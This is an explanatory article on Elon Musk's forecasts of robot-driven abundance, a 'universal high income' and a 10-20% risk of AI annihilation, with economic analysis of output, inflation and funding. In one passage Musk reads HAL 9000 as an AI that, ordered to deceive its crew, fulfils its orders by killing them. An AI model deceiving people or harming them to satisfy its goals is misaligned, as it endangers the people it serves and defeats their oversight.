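# Elon Musk's forecast of AI abundance, universal high income and a 10–20% risk of annihilation

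## What Musk has forecast, and where he said it

Since 2023, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has repeatedly forecast two possible outcomes of artificial intelligence (AI). In the one he thinks more likely, AI and robots produce goods and services so cheaply that nobody has to work and everyone receives what he calls a "universal high income". In the other, which he usually gives a 10–20% chance, AI destroys humanity. He has made the forecast on conference stages, in long podcast interviews and, in September 2026, outside the White House, often mentioning only one outcome.

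A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test or work requirement. Most proposals are meant to cover some or all of a person's necessities. Musk's "universal high income" is a play on the term, and means that everyone would get enough for a high standard of living.

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Musk sometimes uses a stricter definition. In August 2024, on episode 438 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he distinguished an AI smarter than any single person from one smarter than all eight billion people combined, each with a computer.

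An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would count, even if it killed no one. Musk's 10–20% estimate is for the narrower case in which AI ends humanity.

### Musk's part in AI

Musk was warning about AI long before he promised abundance from it. By the end of 2023, he had been saying for nearly a decade that it could threaten human survival, according to *Elon Musk Tells Rishi Sunak AI Will Eliminate the Need for Jobs* (Henshall, 2023). He and Sam Altman were founding co-chairs of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. Musk left in 2018, citing a conflict of interest with his work at Tesla.

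Musk gave his account of OpenAI's founding in episode 400 of the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*, November 2023). He said that when OpenAI was founded, Google employed perhaps two-thirds of the world's AI researchers, and that its co-founder Larry Page did not care about safety and called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Musk wanted a non-profit, open-source counterweight to Google, and says he supplied all of OpenAI's early money, over $40 million. This is one side of a broken friendship, but it explains why Musk helped start an AI company despite being so worried about AI.

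In 2023 Musk again warned about AI and then moved to build it. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In July he announced xAI, his own AI laboratory. Henshall reports that xAI's idea for safety was to make an AI as curious as possible and have it try to understand the universe, because such an AI would be on humanity's side. xAI makes the chatbot Grok, and SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. Tesla is developing Optimus, a humanoid robot that Musk expects to do most physical work.

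So he sells, or hopes to sell, the things that his forecast says the world will want. In the 2024 interview he guessed that factories would one day build a billion or more humanoid robots a year, compared with roughly 100 million cars. His proposed remedies for the risk of annihilation also involve his businesses. They include a city on Mars (SpaceX), a faster link between brains and computers (Neuralink) and an AI that does not lie (xAI). These interests don't make the forecast wrong, but they are a reason to examine the argument rather than rely on his authority. He is also a poor guide on dates by his own admission, having told Fridman that he was "pathologically optimistic on schedule".

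Musk's idea of paying everyone an income was also an old one. In June 2018, when he still presented it as a remedy for lost work, he wrote on Twitter that a universal income would become necessary over time if AI took over most human jobs.

### November 2023: the conversation with Rishi Sunak

Five years later, Musk described the income as part of a general abundance. On 2 November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, interviewed him before an audience of business leaders at Lancaster House in London, according to The Irish News (2023). Sunak had just closed the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, attended by representatives of 28 countries. Hours before the interview, Musk had posted a cartoon mocking politicians who said they took AI's risks seriously. On stage he was friendlier and thanked Sunak for holding the summit.

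Skeptic's *Are Governments Prepared to Keep AI Safe?* prints Musk's conversation with Sunak, lightly edited. Musk had watched OpenAI's language models improve from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and he thought that trend led to an intelligence far beyond the human. He said AI's capability was growing at least fivefold a year, perhaps tenfold, and he expected the steep part of the curve to last a long time. At some point, he said, AI would be able to do everything, so that "no job is needed" and people who wanted one would take it for personal satisfaction. "We won't have universal basic income," he told Sunak. "We'll have universal high income."

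He compared that future to having a magic genie without the limit of three wishes. He thought AI would be something of a leveller because everyone would have access to it. His examples were modest beside that claim. He described a patient private tutor for every child and an AI companion that remembers every conversation, which he thought would suit one of his sons, who has trouble making friends. He did not say how the income would reach people. No tax, payment or institution came up, and "income" in this conversation seems to mean access to AI more than money.

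Musk himself said that stories about genies granting wishes tend to end badly, and he asked how people would find meaning in life when a machine could do anything they wanted. As a partial answer, he said that humans still race each other and find it fulfilling, even though a machine can outrun any of them. Sunak was still uneasy and replied that he believed work gives people purpose, according to Henshall's report of the evening. Four days later, McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, raised the more practical difficulty that workers did not want to wait for robots before getting financial relief.

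For a fuller picture, Musk referred his listeners to Iain Banks's Culture novels, which he called by far the best imagining of an AI future. These science fiction novels describe a civilisation in which vastly intelligent machines provide for everyone and people no longer use money.

He said AI would on balance be a force for good, but that the probability of its going bad "is not zero percent". He gave no percentage for that danger. The Irish News also reports that he said a humanoid robot could chase a person anywhere, and that he called for an off switch that would put such machines into a safe state.

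Musk wanted governments to provide a referee for AI, arguing that every sport has one and nobody proposes to play without one. He expected regulation to annoy Silicon Valley, but said he agreed with the vast majority of the rules his own companies had to follow, and that superintelligence endangered the public in a way ordinary software did not. He thought regulation would be pointless unless China took part. Even officials with no enforcement power would do some good, he argued, if they could see what the laboratories were doing and tell the public. Such oversight would be slight protection against something that might kill everyone, but in 2023 most governments lacked even that.

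### How a percentage came into it

Later the same month, Musk talked with Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher, for more than two hours. In that interview, episode 400, he gave no risk percentage and did not mention universal high income. When he spoke of annihilation, he meant by the expanding Sun, which will one day boil the oceans. On AI, he called himself "somewhat of a Cassandra" and again argued for a referee. He gave the example of Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI and had left Google and voiced strong concerns. Musk asked who would raise such concerns inside the company now that Hinton was gone.

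More surprisingly, Musk had doubts about utopia. When he and Fridman discussed *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that a drug keeps docile and content, Musk wondered whether a world of permanent peace and happiness would become sterile, unable to change and eventually doomed. He also agreed with Fridman that there is war even in the Culture novels, which he had just recommended to a prime minister as the best guide to life with AI. The first one, he said, opens with a galactic war in which trillions die. He was more confident about robots, and thought Tesla could build Optimus for less than the price of a car. He said it might thread a needle by sight in about a year, though he added that he tended to be optimistic about timing.

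Musk put a number on the danger in March 2024 at the Abundance Summit, a yearly conference that Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE Foundation, runs for executives and investors. He told Diamandis that there was some chance AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton that it was about 10% or 20%. Musk gave this loose range without a calculation of his own. He thought the good outcome was likely enough to outweigh the bad one, which is the core of his case for going ahead. He compared making a superintelligence to raising a child of godlike intellect, and said the upbringing mattered. His chief rule for it was that nobody should force the AI to lie.

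Musk came back to it that August, in his fifth appearance on Fridman's podcast, while discussing why we haven't heard from aliens when the universe is so old and so large. One answer is that civilisations run into "great filters", obstacles that few or none survive. Musk said superintelligence might be such a filter, and that he hoped it was not. He recalled that Hinton put the probability of "AI annihilation" at around 10% to 20%, and said that, on the bright side, this made it "80% likely to be great".

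That last step is too quick because it takes the upper end of Hinton's range and then counts every future in which humanity survives as a great one. The subtraction ignores futures that are neither annihilation nor greatness, such as those in which people live on in poverty or under a machine-run tyranny. Musk also didn't say in this interview what would make the 80% great. Neither universal high income nor UBI comes up, and the nearest thing to abundance is his remark that billions of robots are a virtual certainty.

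He said more about how things could go wrong. He fears an AI that follows a badly chosen rule to its logical end. He likes the example of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which was ordered to bring the astronauts to a mysterious monolith and also to keep them from knowing about it. On Musk's reading, HAL satisfied both orders by bringing them there dead. He concludes that training an AI to deceive, even with good intentions, may have lethal results once the AI is powerful enough. Fridman objected that truth is hard to pin down and that people build their own biases into these systems in every direction. Musk agreed but said that one could still aim at the truth and acknowledge some error, as physicists do.

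The other two remedies were more speculative. Musk estimated that people communicate at less than one bit per second averaged over a day, so for a machine that works at trillions of bits per second, talking to a human would be like talking to a tree. He thought Neuralink might raise the human rate a thousandfold or a millionfold and so help keep AI in line with what people collectively want, though he would not call it a panacea. The other safeguard was a settlement on a second planet, since some people would then probably survive a catastrophe on Earth.

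In this interview, Musk gave humans a small role even in what he called a "benign scenario", in which AI stays safe. When Fridman asked what use a superintelligent species would have for people, Musk answered that they might serve as a source of will. He said the thinking part of the brain already works largely to satisfy older and simpler drives, and a safe AI might add another layer that also works to satisfy them.

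### September 2026: outside the White House

By 2026 Musk was proposing universal high income as well as predicting it. In April he called for the federal government to send people cheques. On 29 September he spoke to reporters outside the West Wing beside President Donald Trump, after Trump's lunch for technology leaders. That day Trump had made "SI", for superintelligence, the new policy name for AI, and Musk corrected himself when he said "AI". Musk said the most likely result of AI was an "age of abundance" in which people receive a universal high income, not a basic one (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*).

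Musk gave medicine as an example, saying that with robots and superintelligence, everyone in the world could have better medical care than anyone present had, including himself. A reporter called back that they couldn't if they didn't have a job. Musk replied that jobs would change, as they always had. He said that "computer" was once a job, with whole buildings full of people calculating bank interest by hand, and that nobody wants that work back.

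The reporter raised a valid point that the reply did not address. Stanciuc notes that American health spending reached $14,775 per person in 2024, nearly double that of similarly wealthy nations, and that 26.7 million Americans were uninsured throughout 2025. Many Americans get their insurance through an employer. Cheaper and better treatment would help, but a country can have plenty of medicine and still leave people without it.

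The risk of catastrophe did come up at the event. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*, reports that other leaders discussed the dangers of AI and the need for safety measures, and that Musk said jobs would evolve rather than disappear. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, goes further and reports that Musk argued AI will increase the demand for human labour.

Musk told Sunak in 2023 that no job would be needed, but he has also said that AI will make human labour more sought after. If no job is needed, people must live on something other than wages, and a universal income is an obvious candidate. The case for one is much weaker if demand for human labour rises, because people would still earn wages. Both forecasts can be right only if jobs change first and work ends later.

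## Abundance: why Musk expects robots to make work optional

In an onstage interview at Davos in January 2026, Musk told Larry Fink, who runs the investment firm BlackRock, why he expects necessary work to end. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk said that the output of an economy with many humanoid robots is the robots' average productivity times their number. He expected robots to outnumber people. In the benign scenario, he said, they would "saturate" human wants, until nobody could think of anything more to ask a robot for.

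Musk doesn't set out the steps to this abundance in order, but his interviews add up to roughly this argument:

1. Total output equals the number of workers times the average output of each.
2. Robots will be able to do any task that a person can do, so they count as workers.
3. Robots will build more robots, so their number can grow without any practical limit and will pass the number of people.
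4. Output will therefore grow until it exceeds everything that people want.
5. Prices will fall towards zero, and nobody will have to work for a living.

Nobody can object to the multiplication, which is true by definition. Everything after it is a forecast about engineering, markets or human wants.

Musk expects competition to keep prices low. He told Fink that AI companies will seek as many customers as they can find, that the cost of AI falls almost every month, and that models anyone can download are perhaps a year behind the private ones. This is a decent argument for cheap AI, but it is weaker for robots, which have to be built out of metal, and weaker still for land.

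When Fink asked what would become of human purpose, Musk answered that people can't have both work that has to be done and "amazing abundance for all". He reasoned that if a job still needs a human and only some people can do it, what it produces will be scarce. Care for elderly parents fits this well because, as he said, it is expensive and there aren't enough young people to do it. But the claim is too strong as a general rule, because a society in which everyone had to work one morning a week could still be extremely rich. Nor would having robots do all the necessary work guarantee abundance for all, since their owners could keep most of the proceeds.

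### Putting numbers into the formula

Musk gave no figures for his formula at Davos. *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he told the state-owned China Media Group there would be a billion humanoid robots no later than the next decade. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot adds $25,000 of output a year, somewhat less than the average worker worldwide produces now. A billion robots would then add $25 trillion a year, about a fifth of current world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion.

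| Robots | Output added by each, per year | Total added | Compared with world GDP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $25,000 | $25 trillion | about a fifth |
| 10 billion | $25,000 | $250 trillion | about twice |
| 10 billion | $100,000 | $1,000 trillion | about eight times |

Musk predicts that robots will outnumber people. Ten billion robots, each producing $25,000 a year, would triple the world economy. Shared equally, the total would be about $45,000 a person. That is roughly half of what the United States produces per person today, and Americans still want more than they have.

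So robots must outnumber people, and each one must also produce much more than a person does. Musk has some reason to expect this higher output, because a robot that runs around the clock works more than four times as many hours as someone with a 40-hour week. For that reason, the last row of the table isn't absurd.

The larger problem is that output per robot stays fixed in the table, however many robots there are. Economists usually expect output per worker to fall when the number of workers grows and nothing else does. In a small kitchen, a second cook adds less than the first, and a tenth slows the others down. Economists often model this by making output proportional to the number of workers raised to a power below one. With a power of 0.6, again only for illustration, ten times as many robots produce about four times as much (10^0.6 ≈ 4). Going from one billion robots to ten billion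 would then raise the added output from $25 trillion to about $100 trillion, not $250 trillion, and the average robot would add about $10,000 instead of $25,000.

If power stations, mines, factories and usable land also grow tenfold, the total is again the full $250 trillion. Musk's multiplication therefore works only if everything else can grow as fast as the robots.

### Energy, copper and land

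Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison pressed Musk on this in a February 2026 podcast interview, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*. Musk called Optimus the "infinite money glitch". He said a robot's usefulness is roughly the intelligence of its AI times the capability of its chips times the dexterity of its body. He argued that all three are growing exponentially, and that robots then start making robots. Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, objected that labour is only one factor of production, and asked about the price of land and the supply of copper.

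Musk conceded that the glitch wasn't literally infinite. But he said that harnessing just a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean an economy about 100,000 times the size of today's, give or take a factor of ten. That estimate was too cautious. A millionth of the Sun's output is about 100 million times the electricity the world now generates, so the amount of energy in the universe won't limit the economy within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

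Collison had asked about copper and land, but Musk's answer was about energy. He also assumed that the economy grows in step with its electricity supply. That is a fair rule of thumb for heavy industry, but American electricity use barely grew between 2005 and 2020, while the economy grew by more than a fifth.

In the short run, Musk treats electricity as the bottleneck. He told Fink that chip production was growing exponentially while electricity supply grew by perhaps 4% a year, so companies might soon make more chips than they could turn on. His solution is solar power. He said a square of panels 100 miles on a side could supply the whole United States, and that Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards making 100 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, which would take about three years to achieve. A figure Patel used in February implies nearly twice that area, but either square would cover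 a tiny part of the country. Musk blames the slow progress on tariffs, permits and utilities that take a year to study a connection.

He would rather avoid all that by putting data centres in orbit. He estimates that a solar panel in space produces about five times as much energy as one on the ground, because there is no night, weather or atmosphere, and that it needs no batteries. At Davos he said that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. In February he added that in five years SpaceX would be launching more AI capacity each year than the total on Earth by then.

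Patel had two good objections. Energy is only 10–15% of the cost of a data centre, and most of the rest goes on chips, which are hard to repair in orbit. Launching 100 gigawatts of capacity a year would also take about 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, or more than one an hour. Musk replied that chips are reliable once they have survived early testing on the ground, and that airlines operate far more flights than that.

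Even if Musk is right about all of it, orbital solar power would run chips in orbit and do little for robots that build houses and look after the elderly, which will need electricity on Earth. When Fink asked at Davos whether anyone could send the power back to Earth, Musk moved straight to discussing data centres.

### Slow tasks and scarce goods

Musk knows from his own factories that one slow step can hold up everything else. When Collison asked why AI companies don't build their own power plants, he replied that gas turbines had sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Optimus has a similar problem. According to 克雷西 (2026), in *特斯拉机器人明年交付，目标年产百万台！马斯克：全球没对手*, a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers, the compact gears in their joints, which is about six times current world production. Each robot has about 10,000 parts, and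 Musk has said that output will depend on the weakest link in the supply chain, as 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*.

Whole economies have weak links too. The economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises quickly in some activities, those where it lags take up a growing share of spending. Suppose AI and robots make 80% of all work effortless, while the other 20% still needs people, stays as slow as ever and goes into everything we buy. Even if everyone moved into that remaining work, output could rise at most fivefold (1 ÷ 0.2), no matter how many robots there were. That would be wonderful, but prices would not be close to zero, and people would still have to work.

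Musk insists that robots will do every task, so that no slow fifth remains. If they do, economic theory supports his forecast better. *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models a world in which computers can do all valuable work. It separates "bottleneck" work, which growth requires, from work that is merely nice to have. Once machines do all the bottleneck work, output in the model grows in proportion to computing power, much as it grows with robots in Musk's formula. People may still do some of the other work, but labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero.

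Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that work is heading towards full automation but doubts his timing. She told Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, that AI is getting cheaper while robots remain expensive and specialised. She also argued that after two centuries of improving machines, further gains are harder to find. That argument seems weaker, since machines that can see and plan are a new kind. Her point about cost and specialisation fits what has happened to Optimus so far.

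Some things will stay scarce however much robots produce. Musk told his Chinese interviewer that "if you want a castle, robots will build you a castle". Robots may be able to do that, but they can't build everyone a castle on the same hill. Economists use the term "positional goods" for things that people value partly because few can have them, such as a house on the best street or a place at a famous university. When everyone gets richer, these get more expensive. Even if Musk is right about food, clothes and medicine, he could be wrong that human wants will run out.

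### How his dates have fared

Musk ended the Davos interview by saying that, for quality of life, it is better to be an optimist and wrong than a pessimist and right. Forecasters should not follow this advice, even if it may help people live better.

In March 2024 Musk wrote on X that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year and would be no later than 2027, and that it would be smarter than humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031. In less than two years, both of his predicted dates had become a year or two later.

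Whether AI is now smarter than any human depends on the kind of work. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of a famous prize problem. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Dan Kagan-Kans, November 2026) reports that a committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November. That month, a proof made with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics.

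But also in November, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that the models tended to rely on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Musk's date looks much more plausible for mathematics than for ordinary office work, which AI must also be able to do for his argument for abundance to hold.

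Musk made his best-known prediction about the end of necessary work at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in November 2025, when he said that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, between 2035 and 2045. He also guessed that money would eventually stop being relevant. The job market shows little sign so far that work is becoming optional. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). These figures don't refute a forecast about 2035, but the case for it so far rests on Musk's argument rather than on any trend in employment.

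Musk has drawn opposite lessons from the human "computers" of the past. Outside the White House he used them to reassure people that jobs change. In February he had used them to argue that companies run entirely by AI and robots will vastly outperform any that keep people involved, just as a spreadsheet would get worse if people calculated some of its cells by hand. He expected this to happen "very quickly", but he also said Tesla would increase its headcount as Optimus took on perhaps 10–20% of the work in its factories.

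Musk's dates for Optimus are easier to check. In June 2024 Tesla had two prototypes moving battery cells on a production line, according to The Standard's *Musk primes Tesla faithfuls for Optimus*. EVwire reports that at that month's shareholder meeting Musk predicted more than 1,000 of the robots, and maybe a few thousand, would be working in Tesla's factories in 2025. In January 2026 he could tell Fink only that some were doing simple tasks. He expected them to do more complex tasks by the end of the year and to go on sale to the public by the end of 2027.

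By September 2026 Tesla was building several hundred robots a week, but their hands broke, suppliers couldn't keep up and the AI couldn't generalise, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). In October Musk said that Tesla had installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year, and that reaching that rate would take at least another year. One remaining problem was keeping robots from wearing out after a month, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Tesla's quarterly report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

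On 3 December Musk told shareholders that a useful robot made at scale should arrive around the fourth quarter of 2027, and that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026). So the date he gave at Davos for public sales has barely moved, though it hasn't passed yet.

Musk told Patel and Collison that he expects a slow start, because the output of any new product follows an S-curve, which begins "agonizingly slow", then rises exponentially and finally levels off. At a million a year, a billion robots would take a thousand years to build. To build that many by the end of the 2030s, the world's factories would have to average nearly 80 million a year from 2027 onwards, almost as many as the cars they make now. Musk is counting on robots to build more robots. Patel pointed out that making the first million seems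 to require the manufacturing capacity that the robots are supposed to provide, and Musk answered that a small number of them could close the loop "pretty quickly".

### Purpose without necessary work

Sunak worried in 2023 that people would lose the purpose work gives them, and Musk doesn't dismiss that concern. At VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, he said in May 2024 that in a benign scenario "probably none of us will have a job". He expected no shortage of goods or services in that scenario, and said the real question would be about meaning, which had also come up in his talk with Sunak. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’* (Pringle, 2024) reports two answers he gave.

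One was that people who want a job can have one as a hobby. He has since compared this to playing a sport, or to growing vegetables in the backyard even though buying them is easier. A hobby can offer the pleasure of doing something well, but it offers less to a nurse or bus driver who finds meaning in being needed, because other people don't depend on it. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, described a different problem to Rogelberg: good relationships are a large part of what satisfies people, and most of those relationships now come from work. That seems easier to fix, since people also make friends through sports clubs and choirs, and would have far more time for both.

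Musk's other answer was that humans might give AI its meaning by supplying the wants it works to satisfy, much as he told Fridman that August. In September 2026, he similarly advised young people to get as broad an education as possible so that they would know what to ask the robots for. But he also predicts that robots will satisfy human wants so completely that nobody will be able to think of anything more to ask for, which would leave people without this work too.

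## Universal high income: what it means and whether it could be paid

People who don't work for wages still need some way to get what the robots make. Musk's answer is universal high income (UHI), a phrase he has used both for goods so cheap that everyone can afford them and for government cheques. He also expects money to stop mattering eventually, at which point nobody would need an income.

### Cheap goods, cheques and the end of money

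Musk gave his fullest explanation in January 2026 on *Moonshots*, a podcast that Peter Diamandis hosts with Dave Blundin. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Diamandis had to ask several times how universal high income would work. Musk first answered that everyone could have whatever they wanted, then admitted that he hadn't figured it all out and was open to ideas. His best guess was that "prices will drop". He agreed with Diamandis that universal high income wasn't about taxation and redistribution, and that "universal high stuff" might describe it better.

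In this version, people receive no payments but become rich because a dollar buys far more. That would help anyone who has money, but a person with no job and no savings couldn't buy even a cheap meal. Diamandis raised this problem, saying that someone needs the money to buy all these products. Musk responded by advising people not to save for retirement, because in 10 or 20 years it wouldn't matter.

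Musk had given similar advice on X in December 2025, after the investor Ray Dalio announced a donation to the Trump accounts, new savings accounts for American children. The computer billionaire Michael Dell and his wife had already pledged $6.25 billion. According to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, Musk called the Dells' pledge a nice gesture but wrote that there would be "no poverty in the future and so no need to save money", because there would be universal high income. Senator Bernie Sanders was incredulous and wondered how this would happen, Progressive Hub reports.

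Not saving is unwise even for someone who finds Musk's forecast likely, because people without savings will be poor in old age if he is wrong, while those who saved will have missed only a few holidays if he is right. Many Americans already have little saved. Fortune (2026) cites a Federal Reserve survey in which only 55% of adults had set aside three months of expenses.

Later in the same podcast, Musk said that government is too slow to react to AI, and that the one thing it can do is "just issue people money", as it did during the pandemic, so that nobody starves. By April he was proposing a universal high income paid through federal cheques, which he called "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI" in a post on X that Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* prints in full. He added that it would not cause inflation, because output would grow far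 more than the money supply. In June he wrote that it was better "just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury", according to *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026).

Cheques would help people who have no money, but only if they receive them. The US Treasury might pay every American, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and Musk hasn't said who would pay the other 96%.

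Also in June, Diamandis posted a clip in which Musk said that money would "stop being relevant" at some point. Rogelberg (2026), in *Despite his new trillionaire status*, notes that Musk was about to become the world's first trillionaire. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that by July he expected money to be irrelevant within a decade. He reasons that people want money only for goods and services, so they will have no use for it once there are more of these than anyone can consume. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, adds that Musk has described wages as "a database for labor allocation", which an economy without human workers would not need.

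But money also determines who gets scarce goods. Musk seems to expect at least electricity to be scarce, because he told Diamandis that the currency of the future would essentially be "wattage". If people have to ration electricity, whatever they use to do so will function as money. So if wages disappear, people will probably still need the cheques.

### A large UBI under a new name

*What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, by Karl Widerquist, argues that universal high income is little more than a rebranding of universal basic income (UBI). Widerquist, who has advocated a UBI for decades, points out that people keep the payment however much they earn. It is "basic" because it sets a floor below which nobody's income can fall, so $100,000 a year for everyone would still be a basic income. He and the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs have long favoured the highest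 UBI that an economy can sustain, and never thought that a larger one needed another name.

If "basic" means just enough for basic needs, as Musk seems to take it, UHI differs from UBI only in its amount. It would be a different kind of policy only if it worked differently, for example if robots supplied goods free of charge, or if everyone owned shares in the robots and lived on the dividends. The federal cheques Musk proposed in April would be a UBI if everyone got them on the same terms. He described them as a remedy for unemployment, and if only the unemployed got them, they would be closer to unemployment benefit.

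### Whether the cheques would cause inflation

The standard way to test Musk's claim about inflation is the equation of exchange:

money × velocity = prices × output

Money is the number of dollars in circulation, including bank deposits. Velocity is the number of times a year the average dollar is spent on newly made goods and services. Prices are the average price level, and output is the quantity of goods and services the economy produces in the year. Each side of the equation is total spending, so they are equal by definition.

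On *Moonshots*, Musk defined prices as the ratio of output to the money supply. That ratio is inverted and leaves out the velocity of money, but he correctly concluded that prices fall when output grows faster than the money supply.

Suppose the government increases the money supply by 20% in a year and gives the new money away, while the velocity of money stays constant. If output grows by 30%, prices fall by about 8% (1.20 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 0.92). If output grows by only 4%, prices rise by about 15% (1.20 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.15). So Musk is right that cheques need not cause inflation, provided output grows at least as fast as the money supply.

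The American money supply is roughly $23 trillion. Dividing 20% of that among 340 million residents would give each about $13,500, which few people would call a high income. Paying everyone $50,000 in new money would increase the money supply by about three-quarters in the first year, and output would have to grow by as much to keep prices level. The fastest annual growth in US output on record was about 19%, in 1942, when the country was mobilising for war.

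Velocity can change too, and a fall in velocity delayed the effect on prices of the pandemic cheques that Musk cites as a precedent. In 2020 the American money supply grew by about a quarter while output fell, yet inflation stayed low because people held on to much of the money. By the summer of 2022 they were spending it, supply problems had made goods scarcer, and inflation reached 9%.

Timing matters as much as the eventual size of the economy. In November 2025 Musk guessed that output would be growing faster than the money supply within three years, according to Fortune (2025). But he also told Diamandis that AI will take over office work first, because it can already do perhaps half of it, while physical work has to wait for robots. If so, office workers will need cheques before there are many robots to build houses or harvest food. Most other people would still be earning wages, so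 cheques to everyone would let them spend more on housing and groceries, which AI has so far done little to make more plentiful. Consumer prices were still rising in September 2026, by 3.4%, according to *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026).

Musk has a better case for creating money once output is growing fast. If output grows by 30% and the money supply doesn't grow, prices fall by 23% and total income in dollars stays the same. Mortgages and the national debt don't shrink when prices fall, so borrowers whose pay fell along with prices would struggle to repay. If the money supply grew by 20% instead, total income in dollars would also grow by 20% and debts would become easier to repay. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots* reports that Musk wrote in April that if robots increase output, the government must issue dollars to people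 or there will be "massive disinflation". He presumably meant deflation, since disinflation is only a slowing of inflation.

Some prices could still rise while the average falls. Dramé (2026), in *What Would Henry George Say?*, accepts Musk's reasoning for goods that producers can make more of, but notes that nobody can make more land. If everyone in a city receives a cheque and the number of homes near the centre stays the same, much of the money will go to landlords. Henry George, who warned of this in *Progress and Poverty* (1879), defended a dividend for every citizen, paid out of rising land values. The dividend would return to the public some of what landowners would otherwise collect.

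The government could avoid most of the inflation by paying for the cheques with taxes, because moving a dollar from one person to another leaves the money supply unchanged. Prices might still rise somewhat if the recipients spent the money faster than the taxpayers would have. Widerquist calls Musk's claim about inflation naive for this reason, and expects that taxes will at some point have to hold down spending by wealthier people to make room for everyone else's.

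### What a high income would cost

Musk hasn't said how much a universal high income would be. If each of the 340 million US residents got $50,000 a year, a family of four would get $200,000 and the total would be $17 trillion a year. US GDP is roughly $32 trillion, and Barrington puts all federal spending in fiscal 2025 at $7 trillion.

The last column of the table shows how large GDP would have to be for the payments to equal a fifth of it. That ceiling is arbitrary, but it is a little more than the share of GDP that all federal taxes raise today.

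| Payment per resident, per year | Annual total | Share of US GDP today | GDP at which the total is one-fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $4.1 trillion | 13% | $20 trillion (already passed) |
| $50,000 | $17 trillion | 53% | $85 trillion (2.7 times today's) |
| $100,000 | $34 trillion | 106% | $170 trillion (5.3 times today's) |

The American economy would reach $85 trillion in about 25 years if it grew 4% a year, and in less than six if it grew 20% a year. Musk told Diamandis that growth might reach "high double digit" rates. If he is right, a $50,000 income could soon become affordable.

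All these figures are in today's prices, and falling prices would not make the income easier to afford. If prices halve, a $25,000 cheque buys what $50,000 buys now, but the dollar value of everything the country produces also halves. Shoppers see growth in output as cheaper goods, so treating cheaper goods as a further source of funds would count the same growth twice.

The totals overstate the burden, because many people would pay back much of their cheque in tax. Widerquist and Jack Rossbach estimate that a UBI just large enough to eliminate official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from over 9% half a century ago. That is only about $2,500 per resident, so it must be a net cost, which excludes what better-off people receive and then pay back. Subtracting these repayments would reduce the cost less in Musk's future, where most people would have no wages to tax.

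### Who would pay

Musk has offered no funding plan or bill. Widerquist criticizes him for not saying that the richest people should pay more tax. In July, Musk told The Economist that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", though that is more than he has. Rogelberg reports that his fortune passed $1.1 trillion when SpaceX went public in June. Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $3,200 each. A universal high income would have to come from what robots produce each year, and therefore from their owners.

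Most federal revenue comes from taxes on people's pay, which is a shrinking part of the economy. Employee pay and benefits make up roughly half of gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates, and each percentage point is worth roughly $320 billion a year. That share has drifted down since about 1970, so AI can't be the main cause. But the decline fits Widerquist's view that automation has so far hurt workers through low pay and inequality rather than unemployment, which is still low.

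Reason also doubts that AI will cause mass unemployment. Machines have been taking over tasks for about 300 years, and the number of jobs has kept growing. AI has made translation cheaper, and people buy more of it. Some translators left the trade, but others specialised in legal or medical texts or used AI to work faster. Reason expects most workers to adapt in similar ways unless they are offered generous payments and choose not to work.

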